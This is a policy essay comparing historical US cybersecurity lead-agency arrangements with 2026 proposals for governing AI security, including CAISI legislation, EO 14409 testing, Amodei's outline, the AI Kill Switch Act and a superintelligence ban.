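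Agencies used this arrangement in December 2020, under a president of the other party, after Russian hackers got into several departments through updates to software made by SolarWinds. They formed the group within days. Although everyone had a defined job, by February Senators Mark Warner and Marco Rubio, senior members of the Intelligence Committee, were complaining of a "disjointed and disorganized" response and wanted President Biden to name a leader. The White House answered that Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, was already leading it.

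White House coordination of the agencies was less stable. John Bolton abolished the post of White House cyber coordinator in May 2018, a month after becoming national security adviser. His staff said this removed a layer of bureaucracy, since two other senior officials already covered cyber issues.

That August, Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission. In March 2020 the commission recommended a Senate-confirmed national cyber director with an office in the White House. Its chairs, Senator Angus King and House Republican Mike Gallagher, could help put the recommendation into law themselves. Congress included the post in the annual defense authorization bill, which Trump vetoed over unrelated provisions. Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021.

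The law did not put the director in sole charge of cybersecurity at the White House. Biden had already created Neuberger's post on the National Security Council staff, with responsibility for cybersecurity, before the Senate confirmed Chris Inglis as the first national cyber director in June. Inglis had very little money until November, when an infrastructure law gave his office $21 million. Neuberger ran much of the response to incidents and the work with allies, while Inglis's office wrote the national strategy published in March 2023. The two officials and the president had decided on this division themselves, and it was workable but not set out in the statute.

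### What made a lead last

| Lead | Legal basis | Money and staff | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Homeland Security, 2001 | Executive order | Small White House staff | Coordinate everyone | Lost the main role in just over a year |
| Department of Homeland Security, 2002 | Statute | Those of 22 agencies | Very broad | Survived, but older work suffered |
| White House cyber coordinator, 2009 | The president's choice | Part of the National Security Council staff | Coordinate policy | Bolton abolished it in 2018 |
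| The three leads under PPD-41, 2016 | Directive, on top of the agencies' own statutes | The agencies' own | One function each | Still worked under the next president |
| National cyber director, 2021 | Statute | Very little at first | Coordinate policy, as others also did | The office survived; its influence rose and fell |

A statute kept an office in existence but did much less for its head's influence, as Cairncross later found. The lead roles under PPD-41 lasted, although only a directive assigned them, because each agency had its own budget and a distinct task it was already doing. The FBI would have investigated the SolarWinds attack even if Obama had never signed PPD-41.

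Five cases are a small sample. CISA is also hard to fit to any simple rule, because it had a statute, a budget and a fairly distinct task, and still shrank under a president who disliked it.

Some of these lessons apply to AI better than others. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, whereas Mythos had hurt nobody when it led Treasury to get involved in AI security. Cohen and colleagues think a crisis weakens organized interests' usual influence over how Congress designs agencies, and an alarming test result probably weakens it less. However, an expert quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) said voters in the November midterms were "unhappy about AI".

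There is also much less to merge, because CAISI is tiny. A new department built around it would have to hire most of its staff, so it would disrupt less existing work than Homeland Security did but take longer to become useful. If Congress also moved in the export control bureau or CISA, the Coast Guard's problem would return, because both agencies do work outside AI security. The bureau also licenses machine tools, and CISA also protects dams.

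The earlier reorganizations differ from the AI case most in their timing. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security 14 months after the September 11 attacks, and it created a national cyber director two years and seven months after John Bolton decided to eliminate the White House cybersecurity coordinator. By contrast, another developer's model matched Mythos in about a month.

### The case for a single lead

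Suppose a model passes the government's tests and criminals then use it to shut down a chain of hospitals. The argument from accountability goes like this:

1. Officials take more care over a job if failing at it will cost them something.
2. It will cost them only if Congress and the public can tell whose job it was.
3. When several agencies share the job, each can plausibly blame the others.
4. So one agency should have it.

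EO 14409 is a good example of the third premise, since Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly lead the testing process. The last step is weak because blame improves an official's work only if the official controls whatever went wrong, and a lead agency for AI might control neither exports nor hospitals' software patching. Homeland Security had clear responsibility for the federal response to Katrina, but FEMA's director and his superiors in the department still blamed each other afterward. An agency that expects to take all the blame also has a reason to keep bad results quiet.

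A second argument for one lead agency is that a developer that discovers a theft of its model weights loses time if it has to choose between the NSA, the FBI, CISA and CAISI. Large companies can also look for the friendliest official when several agencies are involved, as Amazon and Anthropic did. Both points are true, but they support a single point of contact, which is a smaller change than a single lead agency. Under Biden's 2024 memorandum, Commerce was the main contact for developers while three agencies tested their models. PPD-41 gets a similar result by requiring agencies to pass on reports of an incident to each other. The government could use either arrangement without moving powers between agencies.

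Another argument for one lead agency is that dangerous capabilities spread within weeks, and every agency that has to agree can cause a delay. The obvious counterargument is Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June. Acting alone let him move fast, but it also left American cyber defenders without the models. Still, if a stolen model were already spreading, a day of meetings could do more harm than a badly drafted order, so there is a decent case for letting one official act alone in an emergency and requiring them to bring in the other agencies soon afterward.

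### The case for several leads

People learn much of what AI security requires through other daily work. NSA analysts watch foreign hackers, and bank examiners know which systems a bank can switch off over a weekend. If the government moved these people into an AI agency, their knowledge would slowly go out of date, so the agency that already does the related work should keep the lead on each job.

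Supporters of a single lead can reply that the agency could borrow specialists for a year or two at a time. They can add that specialists are poor at judging between fields, so neither a bank examiner nor a water engineer is well placed to rank the clearinghouse's flaws. Specialization is a good reason to divide the work, but someone above the specialists still has to set priorities.

The political scientist Martin Landau made the best-known defense of overlap in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He pointed out that engineers duplicate parts on purpose, because a system with backups can be more reliable than any of its parts. Reformers, by contrast, usually treat two agencies doing the same job as waste.

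Suppose a testing agency misses a dangerous capability 10% of the time. If two such agencies test the same model independently, and either can raise the alarm, the capability will be missed 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). With three agencies, the figure is 0.1%.

Adding agencies makes failure more likely, however, when all of them have to succeed. If a response needs three agencies and each does its part 90% of the time, the response works only about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Landau's argument therefore supports letting several agencies test and warn, but not requiring several to agree before anyone acts.

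By this standard, EO 14409 provides little useful redundancy, because its three lead agencies share one benchmark. CAISI's separate tests come closer to a backup.

The biggest weakness in Landau's argument is the assumption that agencies fail independently. Two agencies that use the same benchmark, or the same information from the developer, tend to miss the same things. If half of each agency's misses came from a shared blind spot, both would miss a dangerous capability slightly more than 5% of the time, so the second agency would only about halve the risk. Scott Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article on guarding nuclear sites, added that people work less hard when they expect somebody else to catch their mistakes.

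Overlap also produces more false alarms. If each agency wrongly flags 10% of safe models, two independent agencies will together flag 19%. The extra false alarms would delay developers' releases.

### One coordinator, with fixed leads by function

A middle option would give each job a permanent lead and put one coordinator above them, roughly as PPD-41 does for cyberattacks. For AI, the NSA might lead on hacking tests, CAISI on other tests and on dealing with developers, CISA on getting flaws fixed, and Commerce's export bureau on foreign access. Treasury would bring in the banks. The coordinator would chair the meetings and settle disputes about who does what, but would not run any of the programs.

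This keeps the specialists where they are and gives Congress someone to question. It fits the history reasonably well, since the most durable leads in the table above had one function each. The coordinator would have the same weakness as Ridge and Inglis, because a department that dislikes a decision can appeal to the president. Congress could help a little by giving the coordinator a formal say over agencies' AI security budgets. But the national cyber director already reviews cybersecurity budgets, and that power did not protect Cairncross.

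Fixed lead agencies also work only for problems that somebody has foreseen, and a list written in June 2026 would have been about hacking. The coordinator would need the power to put an agency temporarily in charge of a new kind of danger within days.

Clayton's position resembles this option, except that nobody has settled who the leads beneath him are. As DNI, he also leads one of the functions he coordinates, whereas PPD-41 makes his office responsible only for intelligence support.

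### Who would lead under the current proposals

| Proposal | Who would lead | Main power | Who objects, or what worries them |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363, to put CAISI in statute | CAISI, inside Commerce | Voluntary testing; a seat in White House AI meetings | Its own sponsor thinks the funding too low |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | CAISI | Licensing private auditors of large developers | House Democrats, unions and consumer advocates; a safety group that wants more |
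| Outside assessors under EO 14409 | The NSA, with Commerce setting criteria for trusted partners | Independent checks on the tests | Its own advocates accept that it adds time and cost |
| Amodei's outline | "A qualified agency" | Blocking a release or a training run | Sacks; critics who distrust rules that a developer wrote |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Ordering a slowdown or shutdown | A White House that dislikes regulation |
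| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new cabinet-level agency | Enforcing a ban; reviewing models | Amodei, among others, opposes a pause |

#### Putting CAISI in statute

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously on June 25. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would keep the center inside NIST and let it make voluntary agreements with developers for classified or unclassified tests. The tests could cover hacking as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

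The most useful clause for CAISI may be the one that requires the White House to include the center's director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy. The clause also lets the director send recommendations straight to the National Security Council. EO 14409 only requires the three lead agencies to consult Commerce.

The bill would leave CAISI weak in other ways. It would give the director no regulatory or enforcement power and bar any government from using what a developer shares to regulate that developer's related activity. The commerce secretary would choose the director without Senate confirmation. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, so CAISI's recent silence could continue. The section would expire after five years.

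It might also add to the confusion about who decides what. CAISI would have 180 days to define a "covered artificial intelligence system", in coordination with the DNI, CISA and the president's science adviser. The NSA's director would still decide what counts as a covered frontier model under EO 14409, so a model could meet one definition but not the other.

The bill authorizes $20 million a year, twice what Congress provided for 2026. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to appropriate the money separately. Inglis spent his first months in office before Congress had appropriated money for the office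 its statute created.

The idea has support in both parties and both chambers. In February, Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, reintroduced a bill that would authorize CAISI to promote voluntary standards and create testbeds with the national laboratories (Office of Sen. Todd Young, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026). OpenAI wants CAISI to become the government's "primary institution for frontier AI safety" (*A blueprint for a federal framework*).

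In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a more ambitious plan, a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish reports on their models' risks and hire a CAISI-approved auditor, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The draft would also authorize $100 million a year for CAISI, according to FedScoop.

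The fight over the draft has mostly been about state laws. The draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI's dangers (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which keeps the independent audits and uniform national rules and has Trahan as a cosponsor (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Almost everyone accepts the clause about CAISI, but it could still fail because it is in the same bill as the disputed provisions on state laws.

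Making CAISI's tests compulsory might not change much. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assesses a framework in which every frontier model would need a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's staff and tools.

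#### Checking the NSA, or replacing it

The Federation of American Scientists proposes adding outside assessors to the NSA's process. It compares the plan to FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, in which assessors examine a product and federal officials make the final decision. The federation accepts that another step takes time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the assessors already work under Defense Department contracts. In Landau's terms, the plan adds a second check, as long as the assessors are free to use their own methods.

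The Federation of American Scientists has also published a plan that, by contrast, comes close to a single lead agency. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* recommends an enlarged "CAISI+" that would stay in Commerce, lead national AI safety work and coordinate the response to a crisis. Its testing work would build on what CAISI does now. Coordinating a crisis response is a different job, and CAISI would be asking larger and better-connected agencies to follow it, as ONCD has tried to do.

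Congress could instead build on the national security agencies' own testing. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen, formerly of the NSA, wants lawmakers to put the main elements of NSPM-11 into defense and intelligence legislation, including money for independent evaluation. That would secure testing of the systems these agencies buy but not cover most commercial releases. In a separate assessment there, Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, notes a growing worry that parts of the administration may not feel bound by rules Congress sets. If that is right, it weakens every proposal here that relies on a statute.

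#### Amodei's outline

Amodei wants the government to be able to block a training run as well as a release (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*), a power that no agency clearly has now. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggests a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI systems that build their successors, and controls on the pace of frontier development. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would examine the models (Parekh, 2026).

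Parekh thinks this amounts to something close to a license to train. In his summary, "a qualified agency" would set the capability thresholds, which could mean CAISI, the NSA or a new body. The choice would matter because every developer would have to satisfy whichever agency could stop a training run, as Anthropic had to satisfy Commerce in June. Amodei also asks for a defined administrative process, so that such decisions are not arbitrary or secret. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* made a less sweeping request in June, calling for a "designated agency" and a government power to block or deter the deployment of catastrophically dangerous models.

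The proposals met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Axios reported that Sacks called them "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Karpf (2026) had started from a very different position in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, an earlier response to Amodei's September essay. Karpf asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

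The November outline partly answers Karpf, because an agency with the power to block training would be a real constraint on Anthropic too. It does not answer Sacks, because a large company can afford audits that a small one cannot. OpenAI's leaders published their own essay the same day calling for shared limits on AI capabilities, but according to Parekh, the essay gave the government no role in enforcing them.

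#### Emergency powers and a new agency

In July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to let the secretary of homeland security order a dangerous AI system to be slowed down or shut off. The secretary would consult Commerce and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The secretary could issue an order after a loss of control, or after a model's unintended conduct caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage (TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*).

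The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would amend the Homeland Security Act of 2002 to create a single lead for emergencies. The task is narrow and distinct, which is an advantage, but it would be demanding for Homeland Security, whose main expertise in the subject is at CISA. If Congress added the duty without funding the staff to carry it out, it would repeat what it did to the Coast Guard.

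The proposal that goes furthest is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would ban superintelligent systems, create a cabinet-level AI agency, and pause advanced development until the agency was running and had clear rules, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. The length of the bill's pause would depend on how fast the government could build the agency. Homeland Security opened within months of the law that created it, but it inherited a workforce. Inglis was not trying to regulate anyone, and he still needed most of a year after Congress created his post to get a director's office with a real budget.

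Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Stanton expects that to improve the prospects for legislation, which has largely stalled. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The annual defense authorization act is probably the most promising route, because Congress reliably passes one and used it to create the cyber director's post despite a veto. A short section giving CAISI a statutory basis could fit into such a bill fairly easily, but a power to stop training runs would be much harder to add.
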